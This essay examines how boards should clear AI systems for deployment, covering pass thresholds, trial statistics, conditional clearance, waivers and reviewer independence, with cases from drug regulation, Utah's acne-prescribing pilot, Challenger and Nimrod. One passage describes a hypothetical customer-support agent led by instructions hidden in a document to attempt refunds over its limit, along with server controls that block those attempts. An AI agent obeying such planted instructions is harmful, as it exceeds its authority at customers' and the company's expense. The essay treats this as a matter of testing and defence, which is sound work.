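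The starting figure for an AI system might draw on information from before the review, such as how often the supplier's earlier products failed review, although it can look like mere opinion. Drug regulators face the same difficulty. Draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on using such starting probabilities in clinical trials describes them as information from before the study. *Considering some anti Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) prefers this description to "subjective belief".

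Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that skipping the starting figure and using the upper limit from the trials, for the sake of caution, can lead to bad decisions later. Suppose an agency's present system fails in 0.8% of cases, and a possible replacement has had 299 trials without a failure. If the agency compares 0.8% with the replacement's upper limit of 1%, it will keep the present system. But if every failure rate seemed equally likely before the trials, the replacement's expected failure rate is now 1/301, or about 0.3%.

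All these counts assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Thirty files in ten rewordings each are not 300 independent trials. Matching the mix of cases in real use matters even more. Suppose one kind of case makes up 2% of the trials but 20% of real use, and the system fails on a tenth of those cases and on no others. It will then fail 2% of the time in real use. But the 299 trials will include only about six such cases, and the system has a 53% chance of passing all six. If it does, the testers will report a failure rate below 1%.

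More trials from the same mix won't fix this, because the system's true failure rate on that mix is below 1%. The testers have to sample from the cases the system will receive, or run enough trials of each important kind. With ten kinds and a limit of 1% for each, the second option takes 2,990 trials with no failures.

### Fixing the line before the results

The confidence figures also assume that nobody picks the test or the pass line after seeing results. A system that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 5% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. If its owner can run five fresh sets of trials and submit the best one, the chance rises to 23%. Moving the pass line afterwards has a similar effect.

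*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how often a choice that looks good on one set of cases fails on another. The researchers gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about patient records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system also gave a confidence level with each answer. If that level was below a cut-off, the case would go to a clinician. Otherwise, the system's answer would stand.

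The researchers used half of the cases to find the cut-off that met a reliability target with the least human review. They then tested it unchanged on the other half, where the lower end of the 95% confidence range had to reach the target. When cut-offs only had to meet the target on the first half, 46% passed on the second, compared with 95% when they had to exceed it by at least five percentage points. Chance explains some of the failures, because the cut-off that looks best on one set of cases is often partly lucky. But the second test was also stricter, and a cut-off that only just meets a target leaves no room for uncertainty. One system, GLM-5.2, scored 76.2% against a target of 76% but failed because the lower end of its range was 72.5%.

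The study also shows that a slightly higher line can cost far more. These are the shares of cases that would go to a clinician at three reliability targets:

| System | Target 71% | Target 76% | Target 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.8% | 22.4% | 37.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.0% | 29.6% | 41.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 44.0% | 44.0% | 68.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.6% | 100% | 100% |

Raising the target from 71% to 76% doesn't reduce the amount of work DeepSeek's model can do alone, but it leaves Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with none. Such jumps occur because the systems report their confidence using a limited number of values. Gemini used only five, which left few places to put the cut-off.

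Gemini's result also shows that deciding in advance can rule out a cut-off that would have passed. The cut-off that sent 33.6% of cases to clinicians scored 83.8% on the second half, with a lower end of 80.8%, comfortably above the 76% target. But the procedure had already ruled it out because it hadn't met the target with five points to spare on the first half. Chatrath and colleagues' rules don't allow anyone to switch back without testing on fresh cases. Otherwise the second half would become another set of results to choose from.

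The amount of review depends heavily on how accurate clinicians are assumed to be. The researchers assumed that clinicians get 90% of the cases they receive right, but did not measure this. If the figure is 80%, the average share of cases sent to review, across all systems and targets, rises from 53% to 76%. A board that wants to rely on human review should therefore measure the reviewers' accuracy too.

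The board can also borrow the study's two-step design. It can use one set of cases to see how much review and delay each possible line would cause, then fix the line and judge the system on a second set.

### One line for every use

Because B and H differ from one use to another, a single line will be too strict for some uses and too lenient for others. Drug approval is the best-worked example. By the usual statistical standard, a drug with no benefit has a 2.5% chance of passing its trial. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the chance that would minimise the expected harm from both kinds of mistake. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal, it was between 23.9% and 27.8%, so the usual standard is too strict by a factor of about ten. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the usual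 standard is too lenient by a factor of about two.

An earlier version, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), explains the method. The researchers used US data on the side effects of medical treatment to estimate the harm of approving a useless drug. They set it at 0.07 for every drug, on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). For the harm of rejecting a drug that works, they used the severity of the disease, which was 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. They then looked for the combination of trial size and cut-off that did the least harm, including harm to patients during the trial and from the delay. The 2.5% standard was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases studied, such as cirrhosis of the liver, for which the best cut-off was 16.6%. It was too lenient for the other five, including diabetes, for which the best cut-off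 was 1.3%.

The 2.5% is the chance that a useless drug passes, whereas p in the release rule is the chance that a drug is useless. The rule still determines the cut-off. For pancreatic cancer, B is 0.71 and H is 0.07, so regulators should approve a drug unless the evidence makes it at least 91% likely to be useless (0.71/0.78). For prostate cancer, the limit is 42%. Most drugs that pass would be much less likely to be useless than these limits allow. On the 2015 figures, about 22% of approved pancreatic cancer drugs would be useless.

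These percentages depend heavily on the study's assumptions. The researchers assumed that a new drug has a 50% chance of working, and if this rises to 60%, the best figure for pancreatic cancer rises from 27.9% to 51.2%. They also gave every drug the same side effects, although drugs for deadly cancers are often harsher than drugs for diabetes. Correcting this would narrow the gap between diseases, but is unlikely on its own to close the more than twentyfold gap between pancreatic and prostate cancer. The study is therefore good evidence that a uniform line is harmful, but weaker evidence about where the line for each disease should be.

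The case for separate lines seems at least as strong for AI, since one agency may use a language model both to sort its internal mail and to stop payments. But separate lines give every owner a reason to argue that a system belongs under the most lenient one. Publishing a few classes of use, each with its own line, would leave less room for such arguments than negotiating each system separately.

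### When nobody can estimate the harm

The formula is least helpful when the possible harm is greatest. If a model might help someone build a biological weapon, there is no record of such disasters from which to estimate H, and the benefits of a general-purpose model are almost as hard to estimate. When H is much larger than B, the pass line is roughly B/H, so if two experts' estimates of H differ by a factor of a thousand, their pass lines will differ by about as much. Even doctors, who have far more data, have no agreed method for finding their treatment threshold, despite several attempts.

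Testing can't settle the matter either, because showing that a failure rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. To deal with severe failures, Chatrath and colleagues suggest an optional limit on the average loss in the worst cases, for example the worst 1%. In a test of 375 cases, that average would be based on about four cases. If there were too few cases to support the limit, they would report insufficient evidence and leave the limit unchanged.

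For less extreme harms, a rough range for H is often enough. If H is between 10 and 50 times B, the pass line is between 2% and 9%. The board can release a system with a 0.5% chance of being unsafe and refuse one with a 30% chance without a better estimate of H, unless a further test is worth running. It needs a more precise estimate only for systems that fall within the 2% to 9% range.

A government could prohibit models that risk catastrophe, such as any that gives substantial help with building a biological weapon, whatever their benefits. Nobody would have to estimate B or H, and no owner could win clearance for a dangerous model by promising greater benefits. But assessors would still have to decide whether a given model offers substantial help, and they would sometimes be wrong. They would also have to settle how sure they must be, since a stricter test would keep out more harmless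 models.

Another reply is that a public body should choose the line, because the people who would bear the risk should have a say in how much is acceptable. Montazerhodjat and Lo propose something close to this for drugs. An advisory board of patients, perhaps with doctors, company executives and others, would estimate the harm from each kind of mistake. FDA officials alone would decide on approvals, so that no party could exploit the process. It would then be clear who had made the estimates, though they might still be inaccurate.

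A public body can also use the formula in reverse, to find the ratio of harm to benefit that a pass line implies. If it sets the line at one in 10,000, it is treating the harm as 9,999 times the benefit, and it can publish that ratio for others to dispute. Montazerhodjat and Lo did the same for a conventional drug trial, which gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing and a useful one a 90% chance. They found that such a trial would be ideal for a disease with about 17,500 patients and a severity of 0.02, milder than any of the 25 diseases they studied.

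## What should happen to a system that nearly passes?

Suppose the benefits agency sets a 1% limit on wrongful stops, and the system wrongly stops one payment in the 300 test files. It would have passed with no errors, but with one, the testers can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1.6%. The director points out that one in 300 is still well under the limit.

The board has four options. It can refuse clearance and let the director come back with more evidence or a repaired system. It can clear a smaller system, or a narrower use, that passes on its own. It can grant conditional clearance, which lets the system run within limits while the agency gathers the missing evidence. Or it can grant a waiver, which is a recorded decision to let the system run even though it misses a requirement. US federal AI policy also allows waivers.

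### Refusing and testing again

One wrongful stop in 300 files isn't enough to tell whether the system meets the limit, but testing it on more files could show whether it does, if another test is worth running. Nine wrongful stops would be strong evidence that it doesn't, and somebody would have to repair the system before testing it again.

If the testers run 173 more files without another error, they will have one failure in 473, which would normally support a limit of 1% on the failure rate. But with a second attempt, a system that fails exactly 1% of the time has about a 7.5% chance of passing, up from 5%. For a good system that fails 0.5% of the time, the chance rises from 22% to 36%, so the second attempt may well be worth offering. The agency should write it into the test plan beforehand and use slightly more files at each stage to bring the total risk of passing the 1% system back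 to 5%.

After a repair, the testers need new files, because the developers may have fixed only the errors they saw. The testers should also repeat the tests that the old version passed, in case the repair broke something else. If a failure could cause severe or irreversible harm, Srivastava requires someone outside the repair team to check the result.

### A smaller system has its own gate

The board can also clear a narrower version without granting a partial pass, because the narrower version is a different system with its own pass-or-fail review. For example, if the director now asks only for the system to recommend stops to a caseworker, who decides, the board reviews that system against requirements that fit it.

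The board can't rely on the earlier results alone. Srivastava treats every such change, whether it removes a permission or adds human review, as a new claim that needs its own evidence. Here the claim is that caseworkers will catch wrong recommendations. To test it, the agency could slip known errors into their queue on an ordinary working day and count how many they approve. It should also count the correct recommendations they reject, since a caseworker who rejects everything will catch every error but make the system useless.

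If at most 1.6% of payments get a wrong recommendation and caseworkers catch at least 80% of these, the system will wrongly stop at most about 0.3% of payments. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the system's own. The system's own errors may be harder to spot, because a language model's mistakes can be very well written.

The narrower version must also be unable to do what was removed from its scope. If the software can still stop payments and is only instructed not to, the board is still reviewing the original system. Srivastava therefore wants a mechanism outside the model to enforce every limit on what it may do.

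### Restrictions that block the harm

Conditional clearance lets a system start work with at least one requirement still open. The main argument for it is that some evidence comes only from real use. Old files can't show whether recipients understand the system's letters or whether caseworkers grow careless after a month. The main objection is that recipients bear the risk while this evidence is gathered.

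Srivastava's R-BED method has five possible outcomes. "Deploy" lets a system run within its stated boundary, while "restrict" lets it run only under explicit limits because the evidence is incomplete. "Escalate" sends the decision to a higher authority, "remediate" requires a repair and an independent retest, and "stop" withdraws the system.

A system can't get "deploy" while it is unclear whether it meets a requirement that guards against severe or irreversible harm. If the result is unclear or the system has failed such a requirement, "restrict" must include a safeguard that stops the harm from reaching people, rather than only reducing the number of people exposed, and there must be evidence that the safeguard works.

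Srivastava illustrates this with an invented customer-support agent that can issue refunds. An instruction hidden in a document might lead the agent to refund more than its limit. In the first tests, 3 of 20 hidden instructions led it to try. The testers also forced 25 over-limit attempts. None went through, but 25 attempts are only enough to show that the success rate is below 13.7%. The company had set a maximum of 10%, so the agent may run only in an isolated test environment.

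The company then adds a server check that rejects over-limit refunds, even when the notes fool the model into requesting one. An independent reviewer forces 60 more attempts, and none goes through. Another 60 attempts to reach a different customer's account also fail, because a second server control limits each query to the logged-in customer. Each result puts the upper limit on the success rate at 6%.

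The agent still doesn't qualify for "deploy". The company prohibits all unauthorised refunds, and it has no evidence from realistic use that none will occur. The company can run a pilot on 5% of support tickets for 30 days, with a person still approving refunds. The pilot is justified because the two server controls protect customers if the model is fooled. The 5% limit would not be enough on its own, because a customer whose ticket falls in the pilot would be as exposed as in a full release.

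Those controls could still let unauthorised refunds through. If 6% of over-limit attempts succeeded, there would be a 71% chance of at least one success in twenty attempts. Srivastava accepts this margin only for a restricted pilot with human approval, and says a general release would need a far lower limit.

Nobody has yet tested any of the seven hypotheses Srivastava lists about the method. One is that the rules block decisions experts consider unsupported without blocking many they would support. This matters because such strict rules could produce many false refusals.

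The second rule still seems right. If the benefits system wrongly stops 1% of payments, a pilot on a random 5% of recipients would reduce the number of people wrongly cut off each year from 1,000 to 50, but those 50 would still lose their rent money. If the payments software instead held every stop for two weeks and required a caseworker to confirm it, all recipients would have some protection.

### Drugs approved before the final trial

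The United States has granted conditional permission for drugs since 1992. Under accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease on indirect evidence, such as a biological measurement that probably predicts a benefit. The company must then run a trial to confirm that patients benefit, usually while the drug is on sale.

Many of these trials run late. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), counts 278 accelerated approvals up to the end of 2021. Of these, 104 had unfinished confirmatory trials, and 35 of the 104 had missed a planned completion date. Four of the 35 were between five and nearly twelve years late.

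The figure of 35 in 104 understates the problem. A quarter of the approvals dated from 2020 and 2021, according to BioPharma Dive, so many of the unfinished trials weren't due yet. In a study covered by HCPLive, 54 of 100 trials that were complete or due by September 2021 were late. Companies had completed 27 of those by then, typically about a year after the deadline.

The number of failed trials is harder to determine. Companies or the FDA had withdrawn 13% of the 278 approvals, but a company can withdraw a drug for other reasons, and a failed trial doesn't end an approval by itself. The trial of Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, finished in 2019, more than five years late. The FDA didn't withdraw the drug's approval until April 2023, based on evidence that it did not improve the health of newborns, according to BioSpace's *Inspector General Questions FDA's Accelerated Approval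 for Biogen, Sarepta Drugs*. Exondys, approved in 2016, was still on sale eight years later without confirmation that it worked.

Early approval did help seriously ill patients whose drug worked, because they could use it before the confirmatory trial finished, typically three and a half years after approval. But the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on 18 drugs with overdue trials, and some of those drugs may do nothing.

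Much of the trouble arises because a drug with an overdue trial stays on the market until the company or the FDA removes it. A company that suspects its drug will fail therefore earns more by finishing the trial slowly. Researchers quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, found that manufacturers face few consequences for delay.

Congress strengthened the FDA's powers in late 2022. Pharmacy Times (2025) reports that the agency can now require a confirmatory trial to begin before approval or shortly afterwards, and that it has a new internal council for the pathway. An early start should help, because patients have less reason to join a trial once they can get the drug from their doctor. But an approval still doesn't lapse automatically when its trial runs late. The figures above describe approvals from before the reform, so we can't use them to judge whether it has worked.

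### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Under Utah's conditions for AI in medicine, permission ends unless the state renews it. On 5 October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues first-time acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review.

For the first 100 patients, physicians approve prescriptions before they go out. For the next 400, the AI issues prescriptions itself and physicians review them afterwards. After the 500th patient, physicians check only a sample. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes a weekly sample, while HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes a monthly sample of at least 10% of prescriptions.

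The AI may treat only adults with mild to moderate acne, and it must choose from eight creams and gels. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* adds that the agreement excludes patients who are pregnant or have weakened immune systems. The treatments' most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Like the server controls in the refund example, the short list of drugs therefore limits harm more than the staged numbers do. But it can't stop the AI from mistaking another skin disease for acne, so the physicians' checks still matter.

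A hundred patients reveal little about rare mistakes. If none of them comes to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without serious harm, it could still be as high as 0.6%. Nolla's chief medical adviser says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that the AI agreed with doctors more than 96% of the time in the company's internal tests. At 96% agreement, physicians would disagree with about 16 of the 400 second-stage prescriptions after the AI had sent them. That much disagreement may be tolerable for a skin cream but would not be for a blood thinner.

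The sampling stage is even weaker. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected to an earlier Utah pilot partly because human review in such schemes becomes occasional. Suppose the AI treats 200 patients a month, makes a certain mistake with 1% of them, and physicians check 20. The physicians have an 18% chance of seeing the mistake in a given month, and would probably miss it for three months in a row unless a patient complained.

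The state's general rules for these pilots partly make up for this. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a pilot moves to lighter review when it meets agreed benchmarks, which usually include a set rate of agreement with clinicians. If it misses one, it stays at its current level of review. A pilot's agreement lasts at most 12 months, and the office can extend it no more than twice.

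The wording of a benchmark can matter as much as its strictness. In the earlier pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. Originally, the AI could begin sending renewals without prior review after 250 prescriptions in total, even if nearly all were for a few common drugs. The state now requires 250 in each group of medicines and has removed two drugs from the list.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) had urged the state to suspend that pilot, which it learned of only after the agreement was made. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. Nolla met the board before its own pilot began, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. It is too early to judge the results.

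### Waivers and the Challenger seals

Unlike conditional clearance, a waiver can excuse an unmet requirement without putting anything in its place. It can still be the right choice. If caseworkers wrongly stop 3% of payments, refusing a system that wrongly stops at most 1.6% could leave recipients worse off. In that case the 1% limit is probably wrong, and a board that keeps waiving it should change it openly.

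The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launching on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that two rubber rings should have sealed. NASA's rules required a backup for critical parts. In late 1982 its managers accepted that the second ring might not hold if the first failed, so the joint had no reliable backup. In March 1983, less than a week before the next launch, NASA waived the requirement.

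The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced how damage to the rings came to be accepted. The designers had expected no damage. When it appeared, engineers calculated that hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and tests suggested that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing, so the flights continued. Then a ring from an April 1985 flight turned out to have lost 0.171 inches and never sealed.

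Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, responded by imposing a launch constraint, which formally barred flights until NASA had solved the problem or justified going ahead. He then waived it for six flights in a row. Before Challenger's flight, staff wrongly recorded the problem as closed, so the shuttle flew without a waiver.

The six waivers concerned the joint at the rocket's nozzle, but Challenger failed at a joint between sections of the casing, which had no constraint, so the waivers did not directly let the fatal fault through. Mulloy also had a reason to continue, because he believed NASA's new, stronger leak test would reveal a ring that couldn't seal. But Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to him that if the erosion calculation was wrong for the nozzle, the similar one for the casing was suspect too. Grounding the shuttle might have forced NASA to consider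 whether the casing calculation was wrong.

The physicist Richard Feynman, another member, called the decision-making "a kind of Russian roulette", in which each safe return became a reason to relax the standard. Six safe flights are weak evidence, because at 95% confidence they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%. Even the 24 safe flights before Challenger's last are compatible with a rate as high as 12%.

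NASA's senior managers had no chance to object to the waivers. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the top officials in the launch review knew of neither the constraint nor its waivers, and no procedure ensured that every level of management considered them. The problem extended beyond one manager and one decade. Ride also served on the inquiry into the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board recorded her remark that the accident contained "echoes" of Challenger.

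Waivers for AI systems could become routine even more easily, because the failures may be harder to see than a burnt ring. Suppose the benefits board waives the requirement to tell people why their payments stopped, for the first month only, because the letters aren't ready. Few people complain that month, so the board extends the waiver. But people who never received a letter may not know they can complain.

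### Conditions that can end a clearance

The simplest protection is an expiry date on which the system loses its permission unless the board renews it. Srivastava suggests illustrative limits of at most 90 days for the uses that need the closest monitoring and a year for the least worrying. A clearance also can't outlast the evidence behind it. Where possible, the agency should have the payments software reject the system's requests after the expiry date, so that someone must act deliberately to keep using the system.

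Each conditional clearance or waiver also needs a named approver, but Mulloy's case shows that this is not enough, because he could both impose the constraint and lift it. The request should go to the people who decide on the release, and a second renewal should go to someone more senior. In Srivastava's method, an exception needs a recorded reason, an approver and an expiry date. It doesn't change the status of the evidence, so a missed requirement stays on the record as missed and nobody can mistake permission to continue for a solution.

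The approver should state in advance what will end the permission. Utah can end a pilot at any time and for any reason, but officials may hesitate to do so when a company has paying customers. The refund agent's permission ends if a single over-limit refund goes through or if a monitoring drill fails. The benefits system's permission could end if any payment is stopped without a caseworker's confirmation, which the payments software can detect by itself.

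A material change to the system should also require new clearance. Srivastava's rules for invalidating old evidence don't cover a long series of changes that are each too small to prompt a review. An agency could close this gap by limiting the number of small changes between reviews.

All of these conditions depend on the agency being able to manage without the system. If it has dismissed the caseworkers who used to do the work, the board will find it very hard to let the clearance expire, whatever the evidence, because nobody will be left to handle the payments.

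## Why should the accountable owner not clear the system?

If the director of benefits could clear the payments system herself, she would probably do so too readily, even if she were honest. If it goes live, her queue shrinks and she delivers what she promised, but if it turns out to be unsafe, most of the harm falls on other people. By the time she decides, she has also spent a year building the system and has come to believe in it, and her own staff choose which test results anyone else sees.

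### The owner's pass line and the reviewer's

If a safe system brings a benefit B and an unsafe one does harm H, the board should release a system when the probability p that it is unsafe is below B/(B + H). Someone who weighs only her own gains and losses will use a different line. If she receives a share g of the benefit and bears a share s of the harm, she will release the system when

p < gB / (gB + sH)

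With a benefit of B = 1 and a harm of H = 19, the right release threshold is a 5% chance that the system is unsafe. Suppose the director gets credit for the whole benefit but bears only a fifth of the harm, through a reprimand and a difficult year. Her threshold is then 1/(1 + 3.8), or about 21%. A system with a 15% chance of being unsafe has an expected value of −2 for everyone together but +0.28 for her, so she releases it.

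The owner will also test too little. The test in the earlier example is right 90% of the time and costs 0.02. It is worth skipping only if the risk is below about 0.7%, but she would skip it at any risk up to 3.4%.

The board's incentives can be just as skewed. Newspapers will write about families who lost their rent money, but not about the queue that a refused system would have shortened. If the board gets all the blame for harm but only a fifth of the credit for benefits, it will refuse any system whose chance of being unsafe is above 0.2/(0.2 + 19), or about 1%. It would therefore refuse a system with a 3% chance of being unsafe, even though releasing that system would be worth 0.4 on average.

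The owner's worst single mistake is larger than the board's. Near her line, she accepts an expected loss of about 3.2, while the board never gives up more than about 0.8. But the total loss also depends on how many systems fall in each range. Suppose the agency considers 100 systems with a 3% risk and ten with a 10% risk. The director releases them all and loses 10 on the riskier ones. The board refuses them all and forgoes 40 on the safer ones, so moving the decision from the director to the board would leave this agency worse off.

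Making the two shares equal would fix this, since only their ratio matters. A director who received a fifth of the benefit and bore a fifth of the harm would use the correct pass line of 5%. The agency should therefore judge the board on the useful systems it refuses as well as the dangerous ones it clears. Refused systems don't normally run, so their benefits are hard to count, but the agency could let some of them process live files without acting on the results. It also helps if someone else sets the pass line beforehand, because the board then judges only the evidence, not how much risk to accept.

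### What the owner believes and what she shows

A director who bore all the harm could still decide wrongly if she starts out too confident. With a line of 5%, anyone who initially puts the risk below about 0.6% will release the system even if it fails the 90% test. With the director's own line of 21%, so will anyone who starts below about 2.8%. A director who has watched the system work for a year may well think the risk is 2%, and she may be right. But the test then can't change her decision, so the public shouldn't be reassured that she ordered one.

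Her control over the evidence can mislead an independent board too. Suppose her staff run three independent tests and send the board only one that the system passed. A safe system nearly always passes at least one of the three, but an unsafe system does so 27% of the time, compared with 10% for a single test. A board that started with a 20% risk will think the pass has reduced it to 2.7%, when the true figure is 6.4%, which is above the line. The board therefore needs the record of every test her staff ran, including any they abandoned.

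### Two advocates instead of one neutral investigator

The one advantage of the director's bias is that she will work hard to find evidence in the system's favour. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, use a similar observation to explain why opposed parties can produce better information than one neutral party. In their economic model, a decision-maker can keep to a default or move away from it in either of two directions. Evidence for each move may exist, but nobody can observe how hard an investigator looks for it, so investigators' pay depends only on the final decision.

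For the benefits system, the default might be a small pilot. Evidence of large benefits would lead the board to a full release, and evidence of danger would lead it to refuse. If the board saw both, it would keep the pilot because they would cancel out. Suppose a search on either side has a 50% chance of finding something, and the agency hires one neutral investigator. If the agency pays her when the board keeps the pilot, she can earn her fee by finding nothing. If it pays her when the board moves away from the pilot, searching one side gives her a 50% chance of payment. Searching both sides leaves that chance at 50%, because she earns the fee only if exactly one search succeeds. She has no reason to do the second search, and if she finds evidence on both sides, she has a reason to hide the evidence for one of them.

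Now suppose the agency rewards the director for a full release and a separate team of testers for a refusal. If the testers are searching for evidence, the director raises her chance of a reward from zero to 25% by searching too. The testers' chance rises in the same way if they search while she does. If the rewards are large enough, both sides search, and the board sees the evidence for each.

The advantage nearly disappears when evidence is hard to find. If each search has a 10% chance of success, a second search raises the neutral investigator's chance of payment by 8 percentage points, compared with 9 for an advocate. This model therefore gives much less support for using opposed teams when the danger is a rare failure that few tests would reveal. What the agency can pay for also matters. *Advocates* ties rewards to the decision, while *Partisan Advocates*, a later model, also allows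 rewards for the evidence itself and still finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents.

An adviser with no financial stake can still behave like an advocate. Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, consider an adviser who wants the same outcome as the decision-maker but starts with a different opinion. The more their opinions differ, the harder the adviser works to find persuasive evidence, and the more unfavorable evidence the adviser withholds. Che and Kartik conclude that some difference of opinion is still worth having.

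In all three models, someone other than the advocates makes the decision. This supports letting the director argue openly for her system, funding testers to find fault with it, and having the board judge between them. But if she has forty staff and there are only two testers, the board will hear much more from her side.

### Independent in name

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave (2013), the lawyer who led the inquiry, recalled in his speech *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* that leaking fuel had met an exposed hot pipe.

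The Nimrod aircraft had a safety case, a document meant to show it was safe to fly. The defence company BAE Systems and a project team at the Ministry of Defence wrote it, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave (2009), in *The Nimrod Review*, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers, and held QinetiQ partly responsible. According to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, which reproduces part of the inquiry's summary, the project team signed off BAE's work without reading the reports carefully and failed to properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case.

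So an adviser called "independent" may add very little. In 2010 the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), a separate regulator for military flying. The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* records the regulator's early history, which helps show what independence requires.

One requirement is that the reviewer's reporting line exclude the owner, as the benefits board's does. The MAA's head reports to the ministry's most senior civil servant, not to the commanders whose aircraft the MAA regulates.

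Funding is harder to separate than reporting lines, and a board that reports independently can still have too few people to read the files. Haddon-Cave wanted the regulator to have a protected budget, but the ministry agreed only in principle and funded the MAA through its ordinary planning. The MAA got some of its money and staff from organisations it regulates, and the audit panel found that it had never reached full strength.

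It also matters who appoints and dismisses reviewers, because a reviewer who expects to lose her post for refusing clearance is not free to refuse it. *A Model of PO Management*, an economics paper on secrecy and independence in public bodies, cites the Bank of England, whose heads the government can remove only for specific causes. The agency could give board members fixed terms and similar protection from dismissal, and the director shouldn't choose them.

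Reviewers also need access to evidence that the owner hasn't selected. Haddon-Cave recommended that engineers responsible for airworthiness be able to contact the regulator without going through their usual chain of command, and the audit panel found that they could. At the agency, the person who maintains the test software should be able to call the board without asking the director.

Finally, a reviewer needs some power to block. The MAA can issue directives that require immediate action on an aircraft. The agency can build the block into its software. *ContextNest* (2026), a scheme for controlling the documents that AI agents rely on, prevents anyone from approving a version they wrote. The server enforces this rule, so users can't bypass it by changing the interface. The payments software could similarly reject any instruction from a system the board has not approved.

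A reviewer may have only some of these features. An outside testing firm has its own managers, but if the director picks it, pays it and can drop it next year, it may be less independent than a colleague with a secure job and access to every file.

### How engineers match independence to the danger

Engineering standards require more independence as the possible consequences get worse. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as emergency shutdown controls, assigns each system a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, where 4 demands the greatest reliability. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* reproduces the standard's table of how independent the safety assessor must be, which comes to this:

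| Safety integrity level | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Independent person |
| SIL 2 | Independent person, or independent department in harder cases |
| SIL 3 | Independent department, or independent organisation in harder cases |
| SIL 4 | Independent organisation |

The harder cases include those where the technology is new, the design is complex or the organisation has little experience of similar systems. A language model at a benefits agency would usually meet all three conditions.

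According to Omron, a maker of industrial controls, a firm's own safety body can qualify as an "independent organisation" if its management and resources are separate from those of the developers. A small firm may have to look outside the company even for an independent person. Intertek (2026) advises companies to plan for independence early, because adding it late leads to rework and delay. Intertek sells such assessments, but the advice is sensible.

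Civil aviation takes a different approach and applies independence to separate pieces of work. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, sets objectives that developers must meet and requires independence for some of them:

| Software level | Objectives | Objectives requiring independence | Worst effect of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 | Catastrophic |
| B | 69 | 18 | Hazardous |
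| C | 62 | 5 | Major |
| D | 26 | 2 | Minor |
| E | 0 | 0 | None |

Published counts differ slightly. Rapita Systems, a software-testing company, gives three more independent objectives at each of levels A to D, and Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit* counts 63 objectives at level C. The increases between levels are more certain. *Explicate '78*, a 2018 NASA report by Holloway and Graydon, lists 13 independence requirements that level B adds to level C, which fits either count.

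The standard sets level A for software that could bring down an aircraft and level B for software whose failure would be less serious. Level A adds only two objectives to level B but requires independence for twelve more, so independence is a large part of the difference between their requirements. The exact numbers deserve less weight, because Holloway and Graydon report that the experts who revised the standard mostly agreed that the objectives were needed, but agreed much less on the reasons for them, and least on why each belongs at a particular level.

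The two standards also use the word "independent" differently. According to LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, DO-178C requires the checker to be a different person from the developer, but both can work for the same company and the same boss. In some cases a suitable software tool can do the check instead. The aim is to prevent one misunderstanding from affecting both the program and its test. If an engineer misreads a requirement and bases both the code and the test on that misreading, the code will pass.

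A second person may well catch a mistake the owner missed, but may still yield to a boss who wants the system released. To guard against that pressure, the agency needs a separate reporting line for the reviewer. It has to consider both problems, because an outside board can be free of pressure and still share any misunderstanding the developers have if all its information comes from them.

### The owner knows the system best

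A defender of owner clearance can reply that the director understands the system far better than three officials who read about it for a week, and that this knowledge can outweigh her bias. Suppose a fifth of all systems are unsafe. A board that relies on a test that is right 90% of the time gains 0.34 per system on average, leaving aside the cost of the test. If the director's closer knowledge makes her right 95% of the time, she gains 0.57, even with her skewed line of 21%. Her evidence almost always puts the risk well below 5% or well above 21%, where both lines lead to the same decision.

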